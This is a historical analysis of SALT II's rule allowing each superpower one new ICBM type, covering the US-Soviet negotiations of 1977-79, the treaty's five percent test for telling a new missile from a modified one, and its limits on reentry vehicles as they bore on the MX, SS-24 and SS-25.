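# How SALT II's limit of one new ICBM per side shaped the MX and SS-24 missiles

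## The missiles, the treaty and the terms needed

SALT II was a nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979, after more than six years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Most of its limits were on the number of missile launchers and bombers each country could keep, but one paragraph limited each country to flight-testing and deploying one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The question is whether that limit slowed the improvement of either side's missiles.

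The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* contains the full text. In Article I, both governments promised restraint in developing new types of strategic weapons. Article X permitted them to modernize and replace the weapons they already had, within the treaty's other limits. Each country could therefore improve its ICBMs by building its one new type, or by making changes small enough that a modified missile still counted as an existing type. For size and weight, the limit was a five percent change. A short list of new missiles is thus weak evidence that the rule slowed improvement, because modified missiles may have brought much the same gains.

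### What the missiles did

An ICBM is a rocket that carries a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. SALT II covered land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. An ICBM has two or more stages, each with its own engine and fuel, which burn in turn and drop away. The Soviet RT-2P, for example, had three solid-fuel stages that burned for 75, 61 and 49 seconds, according to *Our Response to the Minuteman* (Tolochko, 2024), a history of the missile's flight tests. The warhead then coasted to its target in a reentry vehicle, the body that carries it down through the atmosphere.

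In 1979 every ICBM launcher the two governments declared was fixed in place. Most were silos, which are hardened underground shafts. Missiles that moved by road or rail came later, and they were attractive because an enemy would struggle to find them.

Early ICBMs carried one warhead each. On 16 August 1968, the US Air Force launched the first Minuteman III, the first American ICBM able to carry multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) (Medema, 2018, *Aug. 16 marks 50th anniversary of first Minuteman III launch*). Above its three main stages, the missile had a small post-boost stage with a liquid-fuel engine. After the main engines burned out, this stage could steer onto a path toward one target, release a reentry vehicle, then change course and release the next toward a different target.

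An attacker with single-warhead missiles needed at least one missile for each silo it hoped to destroy, but a MIRVed missile with ten warheads could threaten five silos, even with two warheads assigned to each. American planners worried most about the Soviet SS-18, of which the Soviet Union eventually deployed 308. *R-36M / SS-18 SATAN*, a Federation of American Scientists reference page, gives an estimate that the ten-warhead version could have destroyed 65 to 80 percent of American ICBM silos with two warheads against each. The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers in 1979, so such an attack would have used about 2,100 warheads and left the Soviet Union with roughly a thousand more on its SS-18s alone.

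Such estimates depended on how accurate the missiles would be in use, which peacetime testing could predict only imperfectly. For example, the builders of the Soviet SS-19 deployed it in haste and discovered only in later training launches that vibration in flight was badly reducing its accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *UR-100N / SS-19 STILLETO*. They then had to modify every missile already in the field.

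### Throw-weight, and the line between light and heavy

Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Throw-weight is the weight of its useful load: the reentry vehicles, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys or other aids for getting past defences. The SS-18 had a launch-weight of about 210 tonnes and a throw-weight of up to 8.8 tonnes. The SS-19 had a launch-weight of about 105 tonnes and a throw-weight of 4.35 tonnes. Tolochko gives the Minuteman III a launch-weight of 35.4 tonnes and a payload of 1.15 tonnes.

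Throw-weight mattered because a missile with more of it could carry more warheads. As Soviet guidance improved, the SS-18's designers could use less powerful warheads, and they raised the number on each missile from eight to ten. Some Western estimates were that it could carry fourteen. The Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2* names small throw-weight as one reason the Soviet Union deployed only 60 of its first solid-fuel ICBM, the SS-13. SALT II therefore limited warheads as well as weight. An existing type could carry no more reentry vehicles than it had already carried in a flight test, and the one new type could carry no more than ten.

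The treaty also divided ICBMs into light and heavy, counting a missile as heavy if it exceeded the SS-19 in either launch-weight or throw-weight. Neither side could test or deploy a missile bigger than the SS-18. Each country's one new type had to be light, but this still allowed the United States to build a missile nearly three times the weight of a Minuteman III.

### The ceilings and the treaty's legal standing

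SALT II set an initial limit of 2,400 ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles per side, which was to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total, each side could have no more than 1,320 launchers of MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles combined, 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles, and 820 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs.

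The two governments exchanged figures on the day they signed. The American total was 2,283 and the Soviet total 2,504, so the United States would have to cut 33 and the Soviet Union 254. Both were well below the ceiling on MIRVed ICBMs, with 550 American launchers and 608 Soviet ones, so either country had room to field a new ten-warhead missile in large numbers. Neither could start building additional fixed launchers, so a new silo-based missile would have to replace an old one. A protocol to the treaty also banned mobile ICBM launchers until the end of 1981.

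SALT II never became binding law because neither country ratified it. Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979, but on 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to delay considering it. As the Federation of American Scientists explains in its account of SALT II, a state that has signed a treaty still has a duty under international law not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until the state makes clear that it will not become a party. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* dates the end of this duty for the United States to 1981, when it announced that it would not ratify.

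From then on the treaty depended on political promises. Carter and Brezhnev had each said in 1980 that he would comply if the other did. In May 1982 President Ronald Reagan promised not to undermine the SALT agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint, and the Soviet government answered in similar terms. The treaty was due to expire on 31 December 1985, but the United States continued to observe it until May 1986.

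Both sides "largely observed" SALT II's limits "until 1986", according to *The End of Treaty Nostalgia*, a 2026 Just Security article on arms control. That is fair for the numerical ceilings, but compliance with the rule on new missiles is harder to judge, because from January 1984 each government accused the other of breaking it or planning to. The treaty's effect on their decisions is also hard to establish, because neither government was legally obliged to follow it. If one held back a missile in these years, money or domestic politics may explain the decision as well as the treaty does.

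### How each side checked on the other

SALT II gave neither country the right to inspect the other's factories or missile bases. Each relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which the treaty called national technical means. Satellite photographs were good for counting silos, but it was much harder to establish a missile's weight from a picture. Test flights were the best source for that information.

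Engineers need the performance data, or telemetry, that a missile radios to the ground during a test. Soviet crews testing the RT-2P collected it at measuring posts along the flight path, including one on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, then spent weeks in the laboratory comparing the missile's actual performance with its specifications. Another country could also learn a good deal about the missile by picking up the same signals at a listening post.

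The treaty protected this monitoring by barring each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or impeding them through deliberate concealment. Each side could encrypt telemetry unless doing so would impede verification, but the two sides could easily disagree over which data verification required.

Such arguments went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a US-Soviet body that the two governments had set up in December 1972, after the first SALT agreements. SALT II gave the commission several jobs:

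- It was to consider questions about compliance and situations that either side found ambiguous.
- The parties could use it to volunteer information that would settle doubts.
- It was to agree on procedures for dismantling surplus weapons, and to keep the shared figures on each side's forces up to date.
- Each party was to notify the other there when it first flight-tested its one new type, if that missile carried MIRVs.

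The commission could discuss a complaint but could not rule on it, so if the two delegations disagreed about whether a missile was new, the disagreement remained unresolved. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, "No mechanisms existed to deal with non-compliance."

### The eight missiles

Soviet missiles go by several names. Soviet forces used a service name such as RT-2P, Soviet negotiators used an RS number, and American intelligence assigned the SS numbers that most English-language accounts use. The choice of name was sometimes political. In the Federation of American Scientists list of designations, the SS-13 is the RS-12 and the SS-25 is the RS-12M, which fits the Soviet position that the SS-25 was a version of the SS-13. Reagan renamed the MX "Peacekeeper" in November 1982.

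| Missile | Other name | Country | Warheads | First flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | LGM-30G | United States | up to 3 in service | 16 August 1968 |
| MX | Peacekeeper | United States | 10 | 17 June 1983 |
| Midgetman | Small ICBM | United States | 1 | 11 May 1989 (failed) |
| SS-13 | RT-2; RT-2P (improved version) | Soviet Union | 1 | 1966; RT-2P on 16 January 1970 |
| SS-18 | R-36M | Soviet Union | 1, 8 or 10, by version | 21 February 1973 |
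| SS-19 | UR-100N | Soviet Union | 1 or 6, by version | 9 April 1973 |
| SS-24 | RT-23 | Soviet Union | 10 | 26 October 1982 (failed) |
| SS-25 | RT-2PM, or Topol | Soviet Union | 1 | 27 October 1982 (failed) |

The MX date comes from the U.S. Space Force's *2nd Gen Ballistic Missiles* and the SS-25 date from the Russian state news agency, TASS (2018). Accounts of the first SS-18 and SS-19 flights differ by some months, but this doesn't matter here because both missiles flew years before the treaty's cut-off date of 1 May 1979.

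Four of the eight first flew after the cut-off, although the treaty allowed only two new types, one on each side. The two Soviet missiles, the SS-24 and SS-25, made their first, unsuccessful flights on consecutive days in October 1982, and the MX followed less than eight months later. Work on all three began before the treaty. TASS dates the start of work on the SS-25 to 1975, and F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Martin Marietta LGM-118A Peacekeeper* puts the start of MX development in the early 1970s. The limit came too late to prevent work on these missiles from starting, but it could still affect how they developed and how many other new types followed.

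The Midgetman first flew three years after the United States had stopped observing SALT II. The missile began to tumble after about 70 seconds and the range safety officer destroyed it, the Los Angeles Times' *Midgetman Destroyed in 1st Test Flight* reported. The first successful flight was on 18 April 1991, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The United States therefore flew one new type of ICBM while both governments were still observing the treaty. The Soviet Union flew one or two, depending on whether the SS-25 counts as a new type.

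## How the two sides arrived at one new missile each

The limit of one new ICBM each began as an American proposal to allow none, which Carter's Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, took to Moscow in March 1977. Over the next two years, he and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, negotiated a limit of one. Two Soviet records cover the March talks. The main evidence for the later talks is American telegrams and memoranda, so Soviet positions appear mostly as American officials reported them.

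### The American proposal of March 1977

On 21 March Vance previewed the proposal for Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. It included a freeze on new types of ICBM, a limit on test flights and a ban on mobile ICBMs, under which the United States would give up the MX. Vance also wanted the Soviet Union to keep about 150 SS-18s instead of 300. In *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* (1977), Dobrynin recorded that when he asked what the Soviet Union would get in exchange, Vance replied that the end of the MX would be sufficient compensation.

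Vance handed Gromyko the full text on 28 March. According to the Soviet transcript, the University of Maryland's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), it contained these terms for ICBMs:

- Neither side could develop, test or deploy a new ICBM, or a mobile launcher for one.
- Neither side could modify the ICBMs it already had.
- Each side could make no more than six test flights of existing ICBMs a year.
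- Each side could have no more than 550 MIRVed ICBMs and 150 modern heavy missiles.

Under the proposal, the United States would halt the MX, whether based in silos or on mobile launchers, and stop improving its Minuteman and Titan missiles. The Soviet Union would stop improving the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 and give up all other new ICBMs. Because the proposal banned modifications as well as new missiles, the distinction between them would have mattered little. It became a lasting source of argument once American negotiators accepted that each side could keep modernizing its existing missiles.

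The proposal was aimed mainly at the Soviet Union's heavy missiles. David Aaron, who worked on it as a member of Carter's National Security Council staff, explained the reasoning in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with David Aaron* (1986). American analysts had found that 150 heavy missiles, even with MIRVs, would not pose a new first-strike threat to American silos. Aaron and his colleagues were not confident that the Soviet government would agree to the cut.

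Brezhnev rejected the American package on 30 March 1977. He called it one-sided and harmful to Soviet security and offered no counterproposal, according to Vance's memoir, which is quoted in the Office of the Historian's *January–May 1977*. The package included a ban on new ICBMs, but that does not seem to have been the part that troubled Soviet officials most. Gromyko's first reply to Vance focused on cruise missiles and on the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that American officials thought could reach the United States. That summer Paul Warnke, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, discussed the package with two Soviet officials in Moscow. Warnke told colleagues at a July meeting that the two officials had objected most to its treatment of cruise missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*.

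### How the exception arose

In May 1977 Vance and Gromyko agreed in Geneva to negotiate a treaty lasting until 1985 and a shorter protocol, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The protocol would last about three years, according to an official summary of the negotiations reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). It would cover issues that the two governments could not yet settle for a longer period, including limits on the quality of ICBMs. American officials wanted to put the ban on new missiles in the protocol and leave a lasting rule to the next round of talks, SALT III.

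They also needed to define a new missile. At the July meeting they chose a definition they called "highly restrictive". An ICBM would count as new if it had a new booster, a changed guidance system, or a changed payload, such as more reentry vehicles.

When Carter met Gromyko in late September, Gromyko offered to ban new MIRVed ICBMs for the length of the protocol. This would have covered the MX but allowed new Soviet missiles with a single warhead. Carter wanted to ban all new ICBMs, because monitoring could not reliably tell whether a missile under test carried MIRVs. He suggested that each side might exempt specific missiles it was already working on. When Gromyko questioned the monitoring problem, Carter added that a country could test a new booster without MIRVs, then fit it with MIRVs it had already tested. Gromyko asked since when the United States had been a technically underdeveloped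 country. The conversation appears in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that evening.

By January 1978 American officials were studying whether to link an exemption for a new single-warhead ICBM to the dispute over the treaty's overall ceilings. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* contains the instructions for this study. It is one of a series of papers in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, set out American positions.

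Vance went to Moscow in April with a different exception. Each side could have one new ICBM, with either one warhead or several, and all other new ICBMs would be banned through 1985. According to Vance, in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, Gromyko tentatively accepted the free choice of warheads on 20 April but said he would have to consult colleagues about the longer ban. The next day he said he would accept the ban in the main treaty, but only if the exempt missile carried a single warhead. Vance's telegram of 21 April also records Gromyko's warning that if the American press reported new agreements, especially on the exception, his government would correct the reports publicly.

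The freedom to choose one warhead or several was therefore an American demand. The United States had no programme for a single-warhead ICBM and saw no need for one, so an allowance limited to such missiles would have been useless to it. The Soviet Union later used the same freedom for the ten-warhead SS-24.

### The Soviet offer of a full ban

By June 1978 Gromyko had proposed a ban on new ICBMs through 1985 with no exceptions. American officials took the offer seriously. In a memorandum that month, Brzezinski told Carter that acceptance depended on a basing scheme called multiple aim points (MAP). The US Air Force would move its missiles among a much larger number of shelters, so that an attacker could not know which ones to hit. If the Air Force could do this with the existing Minuteman missiles while still letting the Soviet Union verify their number, the United States could accept Gromyko's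 ban and keep the MX as an option for after 1985. It could then give a new submarine missile, Trident II, the power to destroy hardened targets.

Brzezinski wrote that if the scheme proved too hard to verify, the United States would need another form of mobile basing and would have to preserve the option of an MX before 1985. Carter underlined the second point and wrote "true" beside it. Brzezinski advised keeping to the existing American position for the time being.

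The American government never accepted the offer. On 12 July Vance told Gromyko that it was constructive because it showed that the Soviet Union could do without its new single-warhead missile. He then argued that if the Soviet Union was willing to accept a ban until 1985, it should be able to accept the shorter American one. Both governments proposed a full ban on new ICBMs at some point and rejected the other's proposal.

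Under the March 1977 proposal, the United States would have given up the MX in return for the Soviet Union halving its SS-18 force. Gromyko's proposed ban included no such cut, and Carter had already accepted in September 1977 that the Soviet Union could keep 308 heavy missiles. The ban would have left the threat to American silos in place and the United States without a new ICBM to counter it.

Gromyko's offer also favoured the Soviet Union more than it appeared to. It included a ban on new submarine missiles, with one exemption for each side. The exempted American missile, Trident I, had already begun flight tests, but the Soviet one, for the Typhoon submarine, had not. The ban would therefore have stopped Trident II while allowing the Typhoon missile to go ahead. The Soviet government also wanted a looser definition of a new missile. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*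 from September 1978 records General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warning Carter that this definition would let Soviet ICBM programmes continue. A ban based on it might have stopped little more than the Soviet Union's single-warhead missile. It is impossible to know whether the Soviet government would have honoured even that limit, because the Americans did not test the offer.

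### The choices in July 1978

Vance opened the Geneva meeting on 12 July by going through the proposals on new ICBMs and the missiles each would affect. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks prints his statement and his reports of Gromyko's answer. The table adds the two new proposals that Vance and Gromyko made that day.

| Proposal | American MX | New Soviet single-warhead ICBM | New submarine missiles |
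|---|---|---|---|
| American: no new ICBMs through 1980 | Blocked through 1980 | Blocked through 1980 | Trident II and Typhoon missile blocked |
| Soviet: one new single-warhead ICBM each during the protocol | Blocked for the protocol period | Allowed | Trident II blocked, Typhoon missile allowed |
| American: one new ICBM each through 1985, MIRVed or not | Allowed | Allowed | One each: Trident II and Typhoon missile |
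| Soviet: one new single-warhead ICBM each through 1985 | Blocked | Allowed | Trident II blocked, Typhoon missile allowed |
| Soviet: no new ICBMs through 1985 | Blocked | Blocked | Trident II blocked, Typhoon missile allowed |
| Vance's compromise, 12 July | Tests allowed, deployment blocked through 1985 | Tests allowed, deployment blocked through 1985 | One each: Trident II and Typhoon missile |
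| Gromyko's answer, 12 July | Allowed | Allowed | No limit |

The Soviet missile in the third column was a planned successor to the SS-11, an older single-warhead ICBM, according to a New Zealand newspaper, The Press (1978). Before Gromyko's answer on 12 July, Soviet negotiators worded every exception they proposed for one ICBM to allow this missile and exclude the MX. The American exception allowed both missiles, because that was the only way to secure the MX before 1986 without asking for an advantage that the Soviet side would clearly refuse. For submarine-launched missiles, the Soviet list of exemptions likewise allowed the Typhoon missile but not Trident II.

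The first American proposal in the table would have restricted the United States very little, although it looks the most even-handed because it would have banned all new missiles. The ban would have run only through 1980, and American officials wanted the option of deploying the MX in the early 1980s. Carter preferred a limit in the protocol that left the MX possible. The MX, the SS-24 and the SS-25 did not fly until late 1982 or 1983, so the ban would not have delayed any of them unless SALT III had extended it.

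Gromyko's offer of no exceptions is harder to explain as a defence of Soviet plans, because it gave up the single-warhead missile, but it makes sense as a trade. The Soviet Union had deployed several new ICBMs in the 1970s, most of them MIRVed and much larger than the Minuteman III. The United States had deployed none since the Minuteman III, as Vance reminded Gromyko. A freeze on new types in 1978 would have left the Soviet Union with the more recent missiles.

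### Vance's compromise and Gromyko's answer

Vance's new proposal allowed each side to flight-test one new ICBM with up to ten reentry vehicles but barred both from deploying one before 1986. He argued that this gave the Soviet side the ban on new missiles until 1985 that it had asked for, while constraining both countries equally.

The conditions followed Brzezinski's instructions for the meeting. The Soviet Union would have to accept the American definition of a new type, a ban on adding reentry vehicles to existing missiles, and one of the American proposals on submarine missiles. It would also have to drop its demand for a limit on how many cruise missiles each bomber could carry.

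Gromyko asked for a recess. When he returned at three o'clock, he dismissed the compromise as a ruse to let American programmes continue while blocking Soviet ones. He then asked whether the United States would accept Soviet positions on all the other open issues if the Soviet Union agreed to two terms. Each side could test and deploy one new ICBM through 1985, with one warhead or several as it chose, and neither side's new submarine missiles would be limited.

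"All other questions" was a large demand, and Vance suspected that the offer was also ambiguous. The next day Gromyko narrowed the demand to three subjects: the Backfire bomber, the number of cruise missiles per aircraft, and the timing of cuts to reach the treaty's ceilings. He wanted to leave the definition of a new missile to the delegations in Geneva. He agreed that a limit on reentry vehicles was sound in principle but tied it to the same concessions.

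Dobrynin told the Americans in a side conversation that the Soviet delegation had brought its proposal to Geneva and had not studied Vance's in detail. The Soviet government had therefore decided to concede the free choice of warheads before it heard the compromise, and it was trying to trade that concession for gains on bombers and cruise missiles. The allowance of one new missile each came out of this bargaining. Neither government seems to have reached it by working out how many new missiles a stable balance would allow.

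Removing the limit on new submarine missiles suited the Americans too. Their first choice in November 1977 had been to ban all new ones except Trident I and the SS-N-18, a Soviet missile at a similar stage. But Brzezinski also wrote in his instructions to the delegation that month that the United States would rather have no limit than one that exempted only the Typhoon missile. The Americans therefore had little reason to resist when Gromyko proposed no limit. Both sides could go on building new submarine missiles, and Brzezinski had already suggested that Trident II could serve some of the MX's purpose.

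### Settling the remaining terms

On 2 September, Carter approved a package that accepted the core of Gromyko's offer. Each side could test and deploy one new ICBM, and new types of submarine missile would not be limited. According to Brzezinski's summary, the new ICBM had to be light and could carry no more than ten reentry vehicles, while a submarine missile could carry up to fourteen. These were the highest numbers either side had tested on each kind of missile. The package included the American definition of a new type, but Carter also approved the Soviet definition as a fallback.

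The fallback is surprising because Jones had criticized the Soviet definition at a meeting that same day. Other officials there thought the difference mattered less. When Carter asked what the difference was, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown said only that the American definition gave extra control over the number of reentry vehicles. The discussion then moved to cruise missiles and the Backfire, which took up most of the meeting.

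Warnke presented the package in Moscow on 7 and 8 September. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Warnke)*, he told Carter how he had explained it to Georgy Korniyenko, Gromyko's deputy. The restrictions on modifying existing ICBMs would not apply to the one new missile. The limit on reentry vehicles would apply separately to each existing type: ten for the SS-18, six for the SS-19 and four for the SS-17. The Soviet Union could not, for example, put ten on the SS-19.

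Later that month Gromyko proposed a maximum of six reentry vehicles on the new ICBM, which would have seriously restricted the MX. American officials decided to hold to ten, pointing out that the SS-18 already had a ten-warhead version. In his briefing for Carter on 29 September, Brzezinski also predicted that the delegations in Geneva could settle the definition of a new type quickly, because Gromyko had shown flexibility.

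The two sides did not agree quickly. When Vance and Gromyko met again on 22 December 1978, they spent the morning on cruise missiles, the encryption of telemetry and the protocol's expiry date, according to Vance's telegram that day. The next day's session went badly. On his copy of Vance's report, *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Carter wrote, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time."

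According to Brzezinski's memorandum on a Soviet message about SALT, three questions about new ICBMs were still open in early 1979. American negotiators wanted a missile to count as new if it differed from an existing one by more than five percent, but the Soviets had not agreed. Nor had the two sides agreed on a cutoff date for which missiles counted as existing; American officials suggested the day of signature or 15 April. They also disagreed about when a new missile counted as developed. The Soviets said this happened only on deployment, while the United States wanted the line at 20 test flights. Brzezinski's staff objected that the Soviet rule would let a country develop many new missiles and deploy them once the treaty expired.

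American negotiators secured the five percent test in the final treaty, which set the cut-off date at 1 May 1979. The rule covered flight-testing as well as deployment, which closed the gap that had worried Brzezinski's staff. According to the agreed statements in the American Presidency Project's copy of the treaty, each side could change the size and weight of its one new missile until the missile's twenty-fifth launch or its last launch before deployment, whichever came first. After that, the five percent limit applied to the new missile as well.

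In return, the Americans gave up much of their original definition of a new missile. According to Brzezinski's memorandum, the delegation already had permission to relax it to match what the United States could verify. Under the American plan of July 1977, a new guidance system would have made a missile "new," but the final test omitted this criterion. It also omitted the separate restrictions on individual stages and on the device that aims and releases the reentry vehicles. Vance had still called those restrictions important in July 1978. Each country could therefore make an existing ICBM more accurate without using up its one new type.

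## How the treaty told a new missile from a modified one

Article IV, paragraph 9 of SALT II banned both countries from flight-testing or deploying new types of ICBM, except for one new light missile each. The paragraph itself defined a new type only by date, as one that had not flown by 1 May 1979. A set of agreed statements and common understandings, which Carter and Brezhnev signed with the treaty, explained how much an existing missile could change before it became a different type. The National Academies' reprint of the treaty places them beneath the paragraphs they interpret.

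American officials had learned from SALT I to get such details agreed in writing. They thought SALT I had stopped the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* (1979) recounts that Soviet engineers then fitted the much larger SS-19 into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. American complaints about Soviet missiles also relied partly on statements that the United States had made alone. Perry's *The Faces of Verification* (1977) quotes Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger admitting that he was not sure such a statement bound the Soviets at all.

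### The five percent test

To decide whether a missile was new, each side had to compare it with the ICBMs that had flown by the cut-off date. A missile was new if it differed from all of them in at least one of these ways:

- It had a different number of stages.
- One of its stages burned solid propellant where the old missile's burned liquid, or the reverse.
- Its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than five percent.

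The treaty counted a missile as new if it was more than five percent larger or smaller than the existing one. A difference of exactly five percent was allowed.

Engineers could replace every engine, or even design a missile from scratch, and the result would still be a permitted modification if it was close enough to an old missile in the characteristics the treaty compared. An existing missile lengthened by six percent would count as new even if little else about it had changed.

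Paragraph 9 covered flight-testing and deployment but not design. The treaty was stricter about missiles bigger than the SS-18, which neither side could "develop, test, or deploy". Under the looser wording for new types, a country could work on several new ICBMs at once, build prototypes and fire their engines on the ground, then choose which one to fly. The restriction began at the first flight, when the other side could also be fairly sure of noticing. Perry, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought a country could hide most of the work on a new weapon except the final stages, such as operational testing. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman were more optimistic in the Mershon Center's verification paper, *SALT II* (1979), judging that the United States had at least a fair chance of detecting secret work at every stage after research. But they too particularly emphasized flight tests, which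 were long and highly visible.

The cut-off fell seven weeks before the signing, so neither country could first test a missile just before the ceremony and claim it as an existing type. The Soviet SS-16 had flown in the 1970s, before the cut-off, but a separate common understanding still banned the Soviet Union from producing, testing or deploying it. According to the official summary reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation, the SS-16 seemed to share components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that SALT II did not limit. American officials feared they could not tell the two apart once they were deployed.

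### An invented missile

Suppose that a country had flown an ICBM before the cut-off that was 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, with a launch-weight of 50,000 kilograms and a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms. The five percent test would allow modifications within these ranges:

| Measurement | Old missile | Smallest permitted | Largest permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 m | 19 m | 21 m |
| Largest diameter | 2 m | 1.9 m | 2.1 m |
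| Launch-weight | 50,000 kg | 47,500 kg | 52,500 kg |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 950 kg | 1,050 kg |

A designer who wanted a bigger missile could not use the full five percent margin on both length and diameter. The missile is roughly a cylinder, so its volume grows with its length and with the square of its diameter. If both grew by five percent, the volume would grow by a factor of 1.05 × 1.05², or about 1.16. At the same density, the missile would weigh about 57,900 kilograms, 5,400 more than the test allowed.

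A bigger missile of the same design reaches the limit on launch-weight before the limits on size. If the designer enlarges the missile evenly, it reaches 52,500 kilograms when it is 20.33 metres long and 2.03 metres wide, an increase of only 1.6 percent in each dimension. If the designer makes it wider but no longer, it reaches the weight limit at a width of 2.05 metres. The missile can use the whole margin for length only if it gets no wider, and it then reaches the weight limit at about the same time. Throw-weight would probably be close to its limit too, because a missile five percent heavier but otherwise similar can lift roughly five percent more.

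Throw-weight is the first limit that a missile reaches if it becomes more efficient without growing. The upper margin is only 50 kilograms, a tenth of a percent of the missile's launch-weight. Each kilogram that engineers remove from the empty last stage lets the missile carry about one more kilogram of payload over the same distance. If a lighter casing saves 60 kilograms, the missile can carry 1,060 kilograms with the same length, diameter and launch-weight, but flying it with that load would make it a new type.

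A country could keep a more capable missile from counting as new by sending the old payload farther, since range was not part of the test. It could also leave the extra capacity unused, because the treaty defined throw-weight as the weight of the payload on board, not the most the missile could lift. On a missile with one reentry vehicle, the aiming device counted towards throw-weight only if it could add no more than 1,000 metres per second to the vehicle's speed, since a more powerful device would have been closer to another rocket stage.

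### Limits on the one new missile

Each side's one new type of ICBM had to be light but did not have to resemble an older missile. The United States later used most of the permitted weight for the MX. To stop a country from using its single allowance for several different missiles, the treaty fixed the new type's properties in steps as the missile was flight-tested.

The first launch fixed the number of stages and the type of propellant in each. A country that began with three solid-fuel stages could not later change to two or switch any stage to liquid propellant. Engineers could still adjust the missile's size and weight to fix problems found in early flights, up to the twenty-fifth launch or the last one before deployment. After that, every missile of the type had to stay within five percent of the size and weight established by then.

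The treaty also required that, over the last twelve of those launches, no two values for the same measurement differ by more than ten percent. This seems to be the same tolerance in another form, since missiles within five percent of a midpoint can differ from each other by about ten percent. The rule would have stopped a country from continuing to test two quite different missiles until the last moment.

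Secretary of Defense Harold Brown expected each Soviet ICBM programme to need about 20 test flights over a period of years, according to the New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979). A programme of that length would end before the twenty-fifth launch, so the measurements would be fixed at the start of deployment. The ten percent limit would apply to flights 9 to 20 but not to the first eight. The new missile could therefore change more than an existing one for most of its development.

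Even after that, the rules left some room for heavier versions. Suppose that launch-weights in the last twelve tests ranged from 48,000 to 52,500 kilograms, a difference of less than ten percent. If the final test set the baseline at the higher figure, later versions could weigh up to 55,125 kilograms, almost 15 percent more than the lightest of the twelve.

Each country had to report the first launch of its new type and tell the other promptly when the measurements became fixed. The second notice mattered because an observer could count the test flights but might not know which was the last before deployment.

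### Why a lighter load did not make a missile new

If the five percent test had applied strictly to both increases and decreases, a country could have turned an old missile into a new type by removing warheads. For example, if a hypothetical missile carried three reentry vehicles of 250 kilograms each, plus another 250 kilograms for the aiming device and penetration aids such as decoys, removing one reentry vehicle would cut the throw-weight by a quarter, far more than the test allowed.

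The treaty therefore allowed a larger drop in launch-weight or throw-weight if it came from carrying fewer reentry vehicles or penetration aids than the type had carried in earlier flights. A country could also load less propellant, but only if it also reduced the payload in one of these ways and the whole drop in weight came from those reductions. Similar exceptions applied to the one new type. None of these exceptions covered changes in length or diameter, or weight saved by redesigning the missile's structure.

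The agreed statements give no reason for this leniency, but the most likely one is that removing warheads leaves the same missile with a smaller load, and usually makes it less dangerous. The SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had each already flown with one reentry vehicle and with several. A missile also flies farther with a lighter payload, so its crew might want less propellant to keep the range the same. Without the condition on payload, though, a country might have claimed that a lighter new missile was an old one with some of its fuel left out.

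Once one missile of a type had flown with MIRVs, the treaty counted every missile of that type toward its ceilings on MIRVed missiles, even those that carried a single warhead.

### Limits on reentry vehicles

A missile could stay within the five percent test and still become much more dangerous if its owner replaced a few large warheads with many small ones. Paragraph 10 therefore limited each existing type to the number of warheads it had carried in flight tests by the cut-off date. According to the Office of the Historian, Vance had argued in July 1978 that this limit would make a ban on new types more effective.

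The warhead limits for Soviet missiles stayed as Warnke had presented them in Moscow. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but had never deployed it with more than three. The treaty paragraph alone would therefore have let the United States add four warheads to each of its 550 Minuteman IIIs, or 2,200 in total. In a separate common understanding, the United States stated that it had no plans to test or deploy the missile with more than three warheads and would not do so while the treaty lasted.

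Reentry vehicles were hard to count in a test because a missile can go through the motions of aiming and releasing one without letting anything go. Some SS-18 tests had included such "blank shots". From 1 May 1979 each of these manoeuvres counted as a release, which stopped a country from practising with more warheads than its missile was allowed to carry. The rule did not apply to earlier flights. According to a note in *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics-United States; Salt II Treaty and Related Documents* (1979), the official figure for the American Trident I submarine missile was seven, the number of reentry vehicles it had released, but would have been eight if simulated releases had counted. The United States could still deploy it with eight, because the limit for submarine missiles was fourteen.

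Paragraph 11 limited the one new ICBM to ten reentry vehicles, but the limit could be lower in practice. Once the missile's size and weight became fixed, a country could not exceed the highest number it had tested on the missile by then. A country that had tested no more than eight, for example, was limited to eight.

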